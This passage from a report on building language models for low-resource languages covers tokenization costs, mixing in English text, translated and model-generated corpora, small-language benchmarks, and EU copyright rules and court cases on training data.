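| Sesotho | 87,709 | +14% | 98 |
| Sepedi | 91,974 | +19% | 7 |

Among the five languages other than English, the less text a language has in the corpus, the more tokens it needs. The counts include the instructions that go with each sentence, so the sentences alone probably differ by more. Still, the increases are modest, which suggests that a tokenizer built for a group of languages can avoid most of the extra tokens. A tokenizer trained on very little text in a script does much worse. It may split the text into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and each Amharic letter takes three bytes.

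Fertility's effect on model quality is less clear. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. In a 2021 experiment, replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks, by about as much as a larger share of the training text did. A 2024 experiment that varied only the tokenizer also showed large effects, but fertility did not reliably predict which tokenizer would give the better model. Meister's own training runs suggest that other measures, such as how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, better predict how well a model predicts text.

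High fertility also makes a corpus look bigger than it is. If a poor tokenizer split the same Basque text into 6 billion tokens, the formula for repeated text would give almost twice as many effective tokens, even though the model would have no more text to learn from.

### Sharing a model with other languages

Most models for small languages also train on English or other large languages. Some of what a model learns in one language helps it in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. A model that has learned from English text that metals conduct heat may need only a little Basque text to state the fact in Basque. Related languages also share vocabulary and grammar that can transfer.

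In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding English text helps when Arabic text is limited to 200 million tokens. They trained about 1,000 models, some on the Arabic alone and others on the Arabic mixed with fresh English. At the largest size, 1.43 billion weights, adding English lowered the loss on Arabic text by 12.9%, while tuning the training settings, including weight decay, lowered it by 3.1%. The best mixture for this model was 10% Arabic.

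To express the gain as an amount of text, they trained Arabic-only models on up to 2 billion tokens. Adding English lowered loss about as much as having three times as much Arabic text. On ARC Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, it helped as much as having eight times as much Arabic, or 13 times with the best training settings. The Arabic-only models barely improved with size on this test, from 29.7% correct at 150 million weights to 32.3% at 1.43 billion. Guessing gives 25%. The best model trained on both languages reached 41.4%.

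Jeha and colleagues suggest that the English text taught the model facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic do not contain. Such knowledge hardly affects the loss on Arabic web text, which would explain why the two measures differ so much. But the questions were American and machine-translated into Arabic, so the test may favour knowledge learned from English text. A test on Arabic literature or local law might show a smaller gain. Arabic is also not short of text. The researchers drew their sample from 55 billion tokens, and it was probably more varied than the text available in a language that has very little.

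Adding English also makes repetition less harmful. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran over 2,000 experiments, including some with limited amounts of German, French and Swahili mixed with English. In these mixtures, models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before their loss on it began to rise. The number of passes follows from three quantities:

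passes = share of the scarce text × total training tokens / unique tokens of the scarce text

If Basque made up 10% of a training run of 480 billion tokens, the model would train on the 3.2 billion Basque tokens 15 times. The best share depends on model size. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million weights and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

Sedova and colleagues also compared a small, strictly filtered set of English pages with a larger set of somewhat lower quality. Late in training, the loss was higher with the top 1% of pages (2.80) than with the next 9% (2.33), because the model had to repeat the smaller set so often. This is a reason for caution about strict quality filters for small languages. Heavy filtering did help in Swahili, but much of the text discarded there was probably not Swahili.

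#### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to the training data can also lower a model's quality. In 2020 Conneau and colleagues found that, in a model of fixed size, adding languages at first improves results for low-resource languages, but beyond some point it worsens results for every language. They called this the curse of multilinguality. The usual explanation was that the languages have to share a limited number of weights. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with 250 languages, but their models had at most 45 million weights.

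*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models of 3 billion weights. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and the number of other languages ranged from 25 to 400 across the models. When the other languages had their natural shares of the remaining text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The average loss in the other languages also stayed about the same.

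The result changed when Foroutan and colleagues gave small languages more weight. Developers often do this with temperature sampling, which makes each language's share of the training data proportional to its amount of text raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 3.3, the value used here, a language with a thousandth of another's text gets about an eighth of its share, so the smaller language's text is repeated over 120 times as often as the larger one's. With this weighting, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the average loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. The researchers blame the poor quality of the text in the smallest corpora, which now appeared much more often in training. Heavy repetition may also have contributed to the higher loss.

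These results are reassuring for large languages but less informative about small ones. At their natural shares, the last 200 languages supply so little text that they hardly affect how well the model learns the others, but it can hardly learn them either. Lombard and colleagues met the same problem on a smaller scale. Afrikaans and English make up 84% of their corpus, and when the team capped each at 25%, the model did worse on their tests. They went back to the natural shares, in which isiNdebele has 0.02%.

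The choice of high-resource language seems to make only a small difference. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. When the added language made up no more than half of the training text, English helped the group as much as Russian did. Russian had a small advantage at higher shares, and combining the two gave the best results.

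DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for others, goes further and attributes the curse to bad data. Its report on the ÜberWeb project, *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026), describes models with 3 billion weights trained on equal parts English and one other language. Better selection of the English text alone improved the results in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Adding separate selection methods for each language raised the gain to 16.9%.

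The company sells this kind of work, and none of the 13 languages in its experiments has very little text. Hindi had the least, with 25 billion tokens in FineWeb2. A developer with that much text can throw away the worst half and still have enough to train on, but one with 5 million tokens can't. The main experiments also paired one language at a time with English, so they did not test what happens when hundreds of languages share a model.

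Longpre and colleagues' ATLAS project (2025) treats the curse of multilinguality as a real problem that developers can plan for. According to DatologyAI, it is the largest study of the subject so far, training on over 400 languages and measuring transfer among 38 of them. Its scaling law describes how performance changes as a model of a given size covers more languages.

These findings can be reconciled because a model with 45 million weights runs out of capacity long before one with 3 billion, and a model uses its capacity better when the text is clean. For a language with very little text, the evidence favours training it together with languages that have more text, as long as the model is big enough and the small corpus isn't repeated too often.

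### Tests in small languages

Developers can correct these problems only if they can measure them, and many languages have few tests written by native speakers. Jeha and colleagues found no suitable easy test even in Arabic, so they used machine translation. Translation errors can make a question unanswerable, and a translated test covers what mattered to the people who wrote the original.

Measuring loss requires no test questions, only text that the model has not seen. But loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Researchers therefore divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Loss per byte still doesn't measure knowledge, as the Arabic experiments showed.

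Where tests exist, they are often small. SIB-200 has 204 test sentences per language, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Lombard and colleagues left isiNdebele, Tshivenda and Xitsonga out of their main tests because the few tests available in these languages do not match those for the other languages.

They could use Belebele for seven of the country's languages. It is a reading test with the same passages and multiple-choice questions in each language, and guessing would score about 25%. The table compares Llama 3, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, with Aya-101, which has 13 billion weights and was built for 101 languages.

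| Language | People who speak it at home (millions) | Llama 3 70B | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.2 | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| Afrikaans | 6.4 | 88.9% | 81.7% |
| Sesotho | 4.7 | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| isiZulu | 14.6 | 42.9% | 64.9% |
| siSwati | 1.7 | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| Setswana | 5.0 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| isiXhosa | 9.8 | 41.3% | 65.9% |

Llama 3 was almost as good in Afrikaans as in English but 50 points worse in isiZulu, which has more than twice as many speakers as Afrikaans. The amount of text is a more likely explanation than the number of speakers, although Afrikaans is also much closer to English. Llama 3 had the same score in siSwati as in isiZulu, even though siSwati has less than 1% as much text in Lombard and colleagues' corpus. This may be due to transfer between the two languages, which are closely related. Aya-101 was weaker than Llama 3 in English but over 20 points better in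 isiZulu, with less than a fifth as many weights.

The gap was even wider in mathematics. A later version, Llama 3.1 70B, solved 87% of a set of word problems in English but 33% in Sesotho, 27% in isiZulu and 19% in isiXhosa.

Meta released these models in 2024. The penalty for small languages has shrunk in newer models, so these scores overstate today's gap, but Burkert and colleagues found that the gap had not closed by 2026. A language like Afrikaans had little left to gain on the reading test even in 2024, and most of the remaining gap is probably in languages with far less text.

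### A small model for South African languages

Lombard and colleagues trained MzansiLM, a model with 125 million weights, from scratch. They made five passes over a corpus of 3.8 billion tokens, slightly more than HPLT 3.0 has in Basque. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, this is about as useful as training on 17 billion new tokens. Training took 27 hours on four graphics processors, which a university can afford.

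Lombard and colleagues trained MzansiLM further on examples of each of the first three tasks in the table. Llama received only instructions and perhaps a few examples, so the comparison on these tasks favours MzansiLM. BLEU and F1, the measures in these rows, both run from 0 to 100.

| Task in isiXhosa | MzansiLM | Llama 3 or 3.1 70B | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning data into sentences (BLEU) | 20.7 | – | 16.8 (mT5-base) |
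| Sorting news by topic (F1) | 78.5 | 68.4 | 97.3 (AfroXLMR-large) |
| Finding names in text (F1) | 48.4 | 8.2 | 89.9 (AfroXLMR-large) |
| Reading comprehension (guessing: 25%) | 27.8% | 41.3% | 65.9% (Aya-101) |
| Exam questions (guessing: 25%) | 22.7% | 34.2% | 32.2% (Aya-101) |

MzansiLM did best at turning data into sentences, where it outperformed models with 4 to 100 times as many weights. It did no better than guessing on reading comprehension and exam questions. It also depended on separate training for each task. When Lombard and colleagues trained one version on all tasks at once, its score for turning data into sentences fell to zero.

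Encoders make better use of scarce data for sorting and labelling text. An encoder processes a whole passage at once and labels it, but cannot write. AfroXLMR-large is an encoder over four times the size of MzansiLM, but AfriBERTa, an encoder with almost the same number of weights as MzansiLM, also scored much higher, with 87.0 on news topics and 85.0 on names. An organisation that only needs to sort documents in isiXhosa may therefore not need a model that can write the language.

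## Making up for missing text: translation, generation and new collection

Repeating a language's text and mixing in English have limited benefit, so many developers also try to obtain more text in the language itself. They translate English pages, have language models write new text, or collect text from speakers and archives. Translation supplies by far the most text, but mainly for languages that already have a good translation system.

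### Translated web pages

For many of Europe's smaller languages, the largest open training corpus now consists of translations. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, which gave about 4.8 trillion tokens. The documents were a random sample of the pages that quality classifiers had ranked highest in a Common Crawl collection.

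The team used small translation models with 75 to 230 million weights, mostly from the open OPUS-MT collection, for all 36 languages, translating one sentence at a time. For 16 of the languages it also ran Tower+ 9B, a language model specialised in translation, and for five of those a version with 72 billion weights. The small models used roughly 1,200 to 2,600 kilowatt-hours per language, and the Tower+ runs averaged about 66,000. Once a small translation model exists for a language, translating a corpus of this size takes fairly little electricity.

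| Language | Translated text (billion tokens) | HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 178 | 1.0 | 182 |
| Irish | 167 | 1.1 | 153 |
| Basque | 128 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Galician | 112 | 3.1 | 36 |
| Icelandic | 152 | 6.1 | 25 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 120 | 51 | 2.3 |
| Swedish | 119 | 112 | 1.06 |
| German | 112 | 609 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 104 | 659 | 0.16 |

Nearly the same pages were translated into every language, so the differences between the corpora probably come mostly from the tokenizer, which splits Maltese into more tokens than Spanish. A developer who trains on several of these languages therefore gets the same facts again in each one.

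### How well models learn from translations

Idahl and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on the translations and others on web text from HPLT 2.0. They compared the average scores in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on OPUS-MT translations reached the final score of the HPLT models after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% above it.

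The English pages had passed a much stricter quality filter than the HPLT pages, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the gain, so the result doesn't show that translated text is better than original text. The comparison still matters in practice for a small language, because filtering its own web pages as strictly would leave very little. But the five languages tested each have between 63 and 336 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, and nobody has yet tested whether the corpus helps as much in Maltese or Irish, where it adds the most.

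The tests may also favour the translations, since many of the tests were originally in English. For each question in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Idahl and colleagues found the 20 most similar documents in the two corpora combined. On average, 82% of them came from the translated corpus.

The result was reversed for Norwegian, which has tests that Norwegians wrote. Models trained on original Norwegian were better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. They also had a higher average over the whole Norwegian test suite. Late in training, however, models trained on translations scored higher on Norwegian versions of two standard English tests of common sense and elementary science.

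The choice of translation system made no visible difference to multiple-choice scores in Swedish, the only language in which the team trained a model on each system's output. But when another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, judged the fluency of the models' sentences in five languages, it rated those trained on Tower+ translations above those trained on OPUS-MT translations. It rated all of them at least as fluent as models trained on HPLT text. In 482 blind comparisons, however, people more often preferred the HPLT models in five of six languages, though some languages had as few as 20 comparisons.

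### Translationese

Translated text tends to have a smaller vocabulary than original text and to keep traces of the source language's phrasing. Linguists call this translationese, and both professional translators and machines produce it.

To measure how translationese affects language models, Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained models on English machine-translated from 24 other languages. In samples of 100 megabytes, the original English had 836,000 different word forms, while the translations had between 351,000 and 611,000. With a gigabyte of training text, perplexity on original English web pages was 15.3 for the model trained on original English and 21.0 for the best model trained on translations. English is the easiest language to translate into and has the best tests, so the damage is probably greater in a small language.

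Translated text did less harm to grammar. The model trained on original English chose the correct sentence from a pair just over 75% of the time, while the models trained on a full gigabyte of translated text ranged from 69% for Javanese to 74% for Swedish. Text translated from languages with syntax close to English gave better scores. A developer working on Galician might therefore do better to translate from Spanish, which also has plenty of text, than from English.

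Even a flawless translation keeps the subject matter of the original. A Norwegian version of an American page about tax returns explains American tax law, and a model trained on it learns nothing about the Norwegian tax office.

Training on some original text afterwards can repair part of the damage. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, pre-trained models on English text translated into Indonesian and Tamil, then continued with 1 billion tokens of original Indonesian or 2.5 billion of original Tamil. They trained comparison models only on original text, using 4.3 billion tokens for Indonesian and 5 billion for Tamil. The table gives the scores of their largest models, which have 774 million weights.

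| Test | Original text only | Translations only | Translations, then original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar (guessing: 50%) | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Tamil grammar (guessing: 50%) | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Indonesian toxic language | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |

In Tamil, models trained on both original and translated text did better than those trained on twice as much original text alone. Translations were a poor substitute for original text in recognising toxic language, which depends on local slang and taboos. Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English before translating it, hoping to reduce errors. The resulting models were worse at predicting original text, probably because the simplified English was less varied.

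### Languages without a good translation system

Translation systems learn largely from existing human translations, so a language with little text usually has a poor system or none. The languages that most need translated text therefore gain the least from it. MultiSynt/MT includes no African language. The smallest of its 36 languages, Maltese, is an official language of the European Union and already had a billion tokens of web text.

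In Kunz's results, the better the system translated from a language, the lower the perplexity of the model trained on its output, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.86. With 100 megabytes of text per language, models trained on translations from Swedish had a perplexity of 38 on English web pages, compared with 64 for Kinyarwanda and 79 for Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. The Upper Sorbian source pages were probably also less varied.

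Tamil is a partial exception. Velasco and Roque's translation system scored 38.7 for Indonesian and only 4.6 for Tamil on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, yet the translations helped at least as much in Tamil. BLEU counts matching words, which lowers scores for languages with many word endings, so the Tamil translations may have been better than their score suggests. A mediocre system may still be worth using if there is enough original text to train on afterwards. Tamil has billions of tokens of original text, but most low-resource languages do not.

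### Copyright in the source text

Translating a text does not remove the copyright in it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the exclusive right to make or authorise translations of their works, and most national laws require permission for translation unless an exception applies. A team that machine-translates a web page or a recent English novel into Basque for training needs a legal basis for translating the text as well as for copying it. Idahl and colleagues gave up their own rights in the MultiSynt/MT database under a CC0 licence, but the texts in it remain subject to the terms of their sources.

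### Text written by language models

Developers can also ask a language model to write new text directly in the target language. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) produced about 540 billion tokens this way in ten Indian languages for Krutrim, an Indian AI company. They usually gave the model a web page and asked it to turn the contents into a different format, such as a textbook section, a blog post or a story. Other prompts described an imaginary author, such as a young software engineer from Bangalore who goes to the gym at night.

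About 80% of the result still came from English material. The team based 383 billion tokens on English web pages, translated another 55 billion from an English collection of generated text, and based only 63 billion on pages in Indian languages.

Software then removed text that was in the wrong language, clumsy or repetitive. In one trial, it rejected about 1% of the Hindi documents that models had written from English pages, but 17% of the Gujarati ones. Models sometimes switched to another language because of the subject. Given an article that mentioned the government of Telangana, a state where most people speak Telugu, one model wrote in Telugu instead of Gujarati.

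To test whether generated text can replace missing web text, Manoj and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text, then continued training with either three more epochs of the same text or generated text. The generated text gave slightly higher scores on five of six tests, but most scores were close to guessing. It scored 51.2% against 50.9% on a test with two possible answers, and 23.6% against 23.5% on exam questions with four. The results are therefore little evidence of which text is better. Repetition was also a strong alternative here because it came to only four epochs in total, so generated text should have a larger advantage where a developer would otherwise need 30.

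A second experiment, which gave more informative scores, took an already trained model, Llama 3.2 1B, and trained it further on a mixture with 30% Indian text. The version with generated text scored about one point higher than the version with web text at judging sentiment and at matching causes with effects, but 3 points lower at deciding whether one sentence follows from another and nearly 5 points lower at recognising paraphrases.

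#### Asking for Hausa and Fongbe

The ten Indian languages all have enough text for models to write them tolerably. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested models on two African languages: Hausa, which has at least 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has about 2 million, mostly in Benin. They sent 150 requests per language to each of two commercial models, asking for folktales, recipes, dialogues and other kinds of text. They counted an answer as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and a language detector identified it as the right language.

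OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini produced an average of 155 usable words per request in Hausa and 57 in Fongbe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 25 and 1.4. Adjovi and colleagues suspect that Google's training data contained less of both languages. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have reduced Gemini's output, because the model normally reasons before it answers, and that reasoning can use up the limit.

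The language detector classified all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa answers as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe answers as Fongbe. Many of the remaining answers probably mixed Fongbe with French or English. Prompts that required Fongbe only, or supplied words to use, raised the Fongbe share to 88%.

GPT-4o Mini produced 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe for less than $0.10. At that price a million words would cost about $3, although a model may well start repeating itself over so many requests. No speaker checked the text, which is the greater problem. In Fongbe, the same syllable can mean "harvest" with a high tone and "build" with a low one, and writers mark the difference with accents. GPT-4o Mini put accents in nearly all its Fongbe answers, but nobody knows how many were correct. Newer models may do better than these two.

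Adjovi and colleagues did not train a model on the text either. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) describes a related experiment that added about 500 sentences from Gemini to small labelled datasets in Fongbe. The score for finding names fell from 84.2 to 82.4, while accuracy at identifying parts of speech rose from 85.4% to 85.8%. A wrong label in such datasets does more harm than an odd phrase would in pre-training, but the results give little reason to expect much from generated Fongbe.

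For languages that rarely appear in training data, *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) explores adding missing words to the prompt from human-compiled vocabularies. This method still relies on people to collect the words.

### Collecting new text

Text collected from speakers and archives avoids translationese and can cover local subjects. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi and Eiselen, 2026) lists Fongbe text on a wider range of subjects as a priority, because earlier projects in the language concentrated on speech.

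*Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of such work in Kenya. Kidaw'ida, one of the project's three languages, has about half a million speakers and few publications apart from the Bible and a hymn book. Some contributors wanted to copy sentences from the Bible, but most Bibles in Kenya's local languages are under copyright, so the team told contributors to use it only as inspiration for their own sentences.

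Other contributors recorded conversations and transcribed them, replacing any words from other languages. Experienced speakers on a monthly salary corrected the results, and the other contributors received small payments. The project collected 30,000 sentences each in Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, all translated into Kiswahili. Mbogho and colleagues do not give the total cost, but they found that initial enthusiasm faded and that it takes money to keep people contributing.

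Other projects have produced similar amounts or less. Mbogho and colleagues mention a project that produced 40,000 sentence pairs for each of five languages in Uganda. Some contributors without computers wrote by hand, and others typed up the pages. *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026* (Matfunjwa, Setaka and colleagues, 2026), which also contains the Hausa and Fongbe study, describes a corpus of ten folk tales in Ògè, a Nigerian language, totalling about 4,667 tokens.

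Commissioned writing is too slow to fill a pre-training corpus. A writer who finishes 1,000 words a day for 250 working days a year produces 250,000 words annually. A hundred such writers would need about sixty years to match the amount of Basque text in HPLT 3.0.

Scanning is faster where a printed archive exists. Character recognition software has to separate columns, captions and advertisements, then identify each letter. It works best on the languages and typefaces its developers trained it for, so unusual accents or old spellings cause more errors. If it misreads one letter in a hundred and words average six letters, about 6% of words contain a mistake. In the weekly newspaper's archive of 40 million words, that would be over 2 million words. A dictionary helps find these errors, but a small language may not have a complete one in digital form.

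The table compares these amounts, assuming ten words per sentence and two tokens per word where only a word count exists. The last column shows how large a model the text could support with four epochs of training and the usual 20 tokens per weight.

| Text | Approximate tokens | Model size it supports (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable Fongbe from GPT-4o Mini | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| One year of Kidaw'ida collection | 600,000 | 110,000 |
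| Seventy years of the weekly newspaper | 80 million | 15 million |
| Basque in HPLT 3.0 | 3.2 billion | 600 million |
| Basque in MultiSynt/MT | 128 billion | 24 billion |

Meta trained its 2023 model Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, over three million times as many as the year of work in Kidaw'ida produced. Only the Basque corpora are large enough to train even a model as small as MzansiLM.

Small collections may be more valuable for building other tools. Thirty thousand clean sentences on everyday subjects could help a language detector find pages that a detector trained on the Bible misses. Sentences with translations can also improve a translation system, which can then produce text in bulk. *The African Languages Lab* (2026) reports that further training on targeted data raised translation scores by an average of 15 BLEU points across 31 languages. Its model has only a billion weights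 but matched or beat Google Translate in several of those languages, including Yoruba and Twi.

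## When the law allows text to be copied for training

Whether a team may copy a newspaper archive in its language depends largely on the country where it does the copying. The European Union has two copyright exceptions for this kind of copying. Legislators wrote them in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and courts are still working out how they apply to language models.

### Two exceptions in EU law

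In EU law, the exclusive right to copy a work covers temporary and partial copies. *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) requires every member state to make two exceptions to this right for text and data mining. Text and data mining means any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
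| Who may copy | Research organisations, and heritage institutions such as libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Access to the text | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the rights holder refuse? | No | Yes, by opting out |
| How long copies may be kept | As long as research needs them, including to verify results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

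A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body that is non-profit, reinvests its profits in research or has a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A body does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, lawful access includes subscriptions, open licences and anything free to read online.

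Suppose the weekly newspaper with 40 million words of scanned text is in an EU country. If training counts as mining, a university can download the free scans under Article 3 and train on them for research, even if the publisher objects. It may keep the files to check its results later. A start-up can download the same scans under Article 4, but it has to delete them once the mining no longer requires them. White and Bogataj Jančič's *Articles 3-4*, a guide that presents the views of library and public-domain advocates, describes the university's right to keep a copy as the main difference between the two exceptions. If the publisher opts out, the start-up needs a licence for all 40 million words.

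Neither exception grants access to paywalled text, so the university has to subscribe before it can mine the issues that the publisher sells. Printed volumes are harder because the definition of mining refers to text in digital form. Article 6 of the directive lets libraries and archives copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them, and a national library could then arguably mine those scans.

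Both exceptions also cover only copying. Neither mentions translation, so a team that wants to machine-translate protected Spanish pages into Galician needs a legal basis for it in national law. Sharing the finished corpus with another team is also separate from copying, so the exceptions don't cover it either.

A German appeal court in Hamburg has interpreted the research exception broadly. A photographer had sued LAION, a non-profit that published a dataset of links to billions of captioned images. The court held that building such a dataset is a methodical and verifiable way of gaining knowledge, and so counts as applied research. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court also treated the later use of the dataset for AI training as scientific research. LAION pursued no commercial purpose, and nobody had shown that a company controlled it or got privileged access. A public institute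 that builds a Basque corpus would be in much the same position, although the ruling does not bind courts outside Germany.

### What counts as an opt-out

For text on the web, a publisher that wants to stay out of Article 4 must reserve its rights in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. The usual tool is the robots.txt file. National courts disagree about whether an ordinary written notice is enough:

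- In Denmark, a court accepted a clear notice on an ordinary web page, with no entry in robots.txt, as Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* reports.
- The Hamburg court also considered the opt-out in the LAION case, although it did not need to. It found that a reservation in plain English had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021.
- Dutch publishers lost a case after the defendant argued that their robots.txt file excluded only certain AI crawlers. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* infers from the ruling that a rights holder has to prove its opt-out was valid.
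- A Hungarian court decided in 2024 that a plaintiff had not opted out in the form the law requires, so a search engine could go on using its material.

The Danish and Hamburg rulings may be compatible, because software reads prose much better now than it did in 2021. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took this view in November 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that sites can use to refuse to let Google train on their pages. A reservation in a site's terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can interpret it reliably.

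That condition could work against publishers in small languages. A crawler that can interpret a notice in English may well miss the same notice in Sami or Maltese, since models handle those languages less well. A village newspaper would be safer adding two lines to robots.txt, if someone there knows how. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, which should make opting out easier.

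### Like Company v Google

Szpunar gave his views in the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals, one of which reported in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini added a 25-metre pool and local critics of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

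Like Company sued in Budapest under the press publishers' right, which covers online uses of news and is separate from copyright. It confirmed that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about the chatbot's answers. In the other two, it asked whether training a model on press articles is an act of reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it.

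In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. The questions were hypothetical because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an online use of a news publication. He discussed them anyway for completeness, but warned that his views on these hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

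#### Training as copying

His first conclusion is that training on protected works involves reproducing them. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded article, had argued that training as such is not reproduction, and that Article 4 would cover it even if it were. Developers can train under both positions, but the two differ on opt-outs. If training involves no copying, a rights holder can at most object to the copies a developer makes while collecting and preparing the corpus.

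Szpunar then concludes that the mining exception generally covers the copying, provided that developers respect valid opt-outs, do not take text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and do not get around technical barriers.

Szpunar also had to consider the three-step test, a rule in international treaties and EU law. It allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. Rights holders say that training fails this test because some developers now pay for licences and a free exception removes that income. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. He still finds that the exception passes, and notes the considerable cost of negotiating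 licences one by one.

Schrepel finds that 34 of the opinion's 239 points rest on claims about the market, and that 18 of those 34 cite no source. He does not say that the claims are wrong. The claim about negotiating costs is plausible for a corpus drawn from millions of websites, but weaker for a language with three newspapers and a handful of book publishers, because a developer could talk to all of them in a month.

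#### Who disagrees, and what comes next

Other lawyers had been more cautious about the exception. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, thought it could cover some operations in training a generative model, but certainly not every stage from preparing a dataset to producing an output. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which represents many more countries than the EU, also doubts that the mining exceptions apply to generative AI. But the think tank CEPA reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, has insisted that they do cover training.

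The headline of Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) refers to the rest of the opinion, which is about chatbot answers. Gemini can fetch a current article and build its answer from it, which Szpunar considers an online use. Anyone may repeat the article's facts, but this use may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got past a paywall or a block on crawlers, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original.

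The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of 3 November, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), announced that the judges were beginning their deliberations. They had set no date for a judgment. If they follow Szpunar and reject the training questions as inadmissible, they will leave the main question for small-language corpora undecided, and developers will have only his provisional view to guide them.

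Legislators may act before the Court rules. On 10 March 2026, the day the Court heard the case, the European Parliament called for additional rules on licensing and transparency. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has since begun a review of EU copyright law that deals partly with generative AI.

### Text that a model has memorised

A developer that was entitled to copy a text for training may still be liable if the model can reproduce it. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) recounts that the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had used the lyrics of nine authors unlawfully. ChatGPT had returned recognisable parts of the songs in response to simple requests.

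The Munich judges accepted that Article 4 can apply to training. In their view, it covers the copies a developer makes to analyse text, for instance when assembling a corpus. But they found that a model that can return the lyrics contains a copy of them in its weights, and that this copy goes beyond analysis. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the requests.

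Critics of the ruling think it goes too far. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook training for copying. Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, doubts that a fifteen-word fragment many people could have memorized as teenagers justifies the full force of copyright law. A week before the ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result on related facts in Getty Images v Stability AI. It held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy under British law, because the model does not store the pictures it was trained on.

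The Munich view could be a particular problem for small languages if other courts adopt it. A developer with billions of English pages can train on each page once, but one working in Basque has to repeat the text, which encourages memorisation. Removing duplicates and limiting epochs reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

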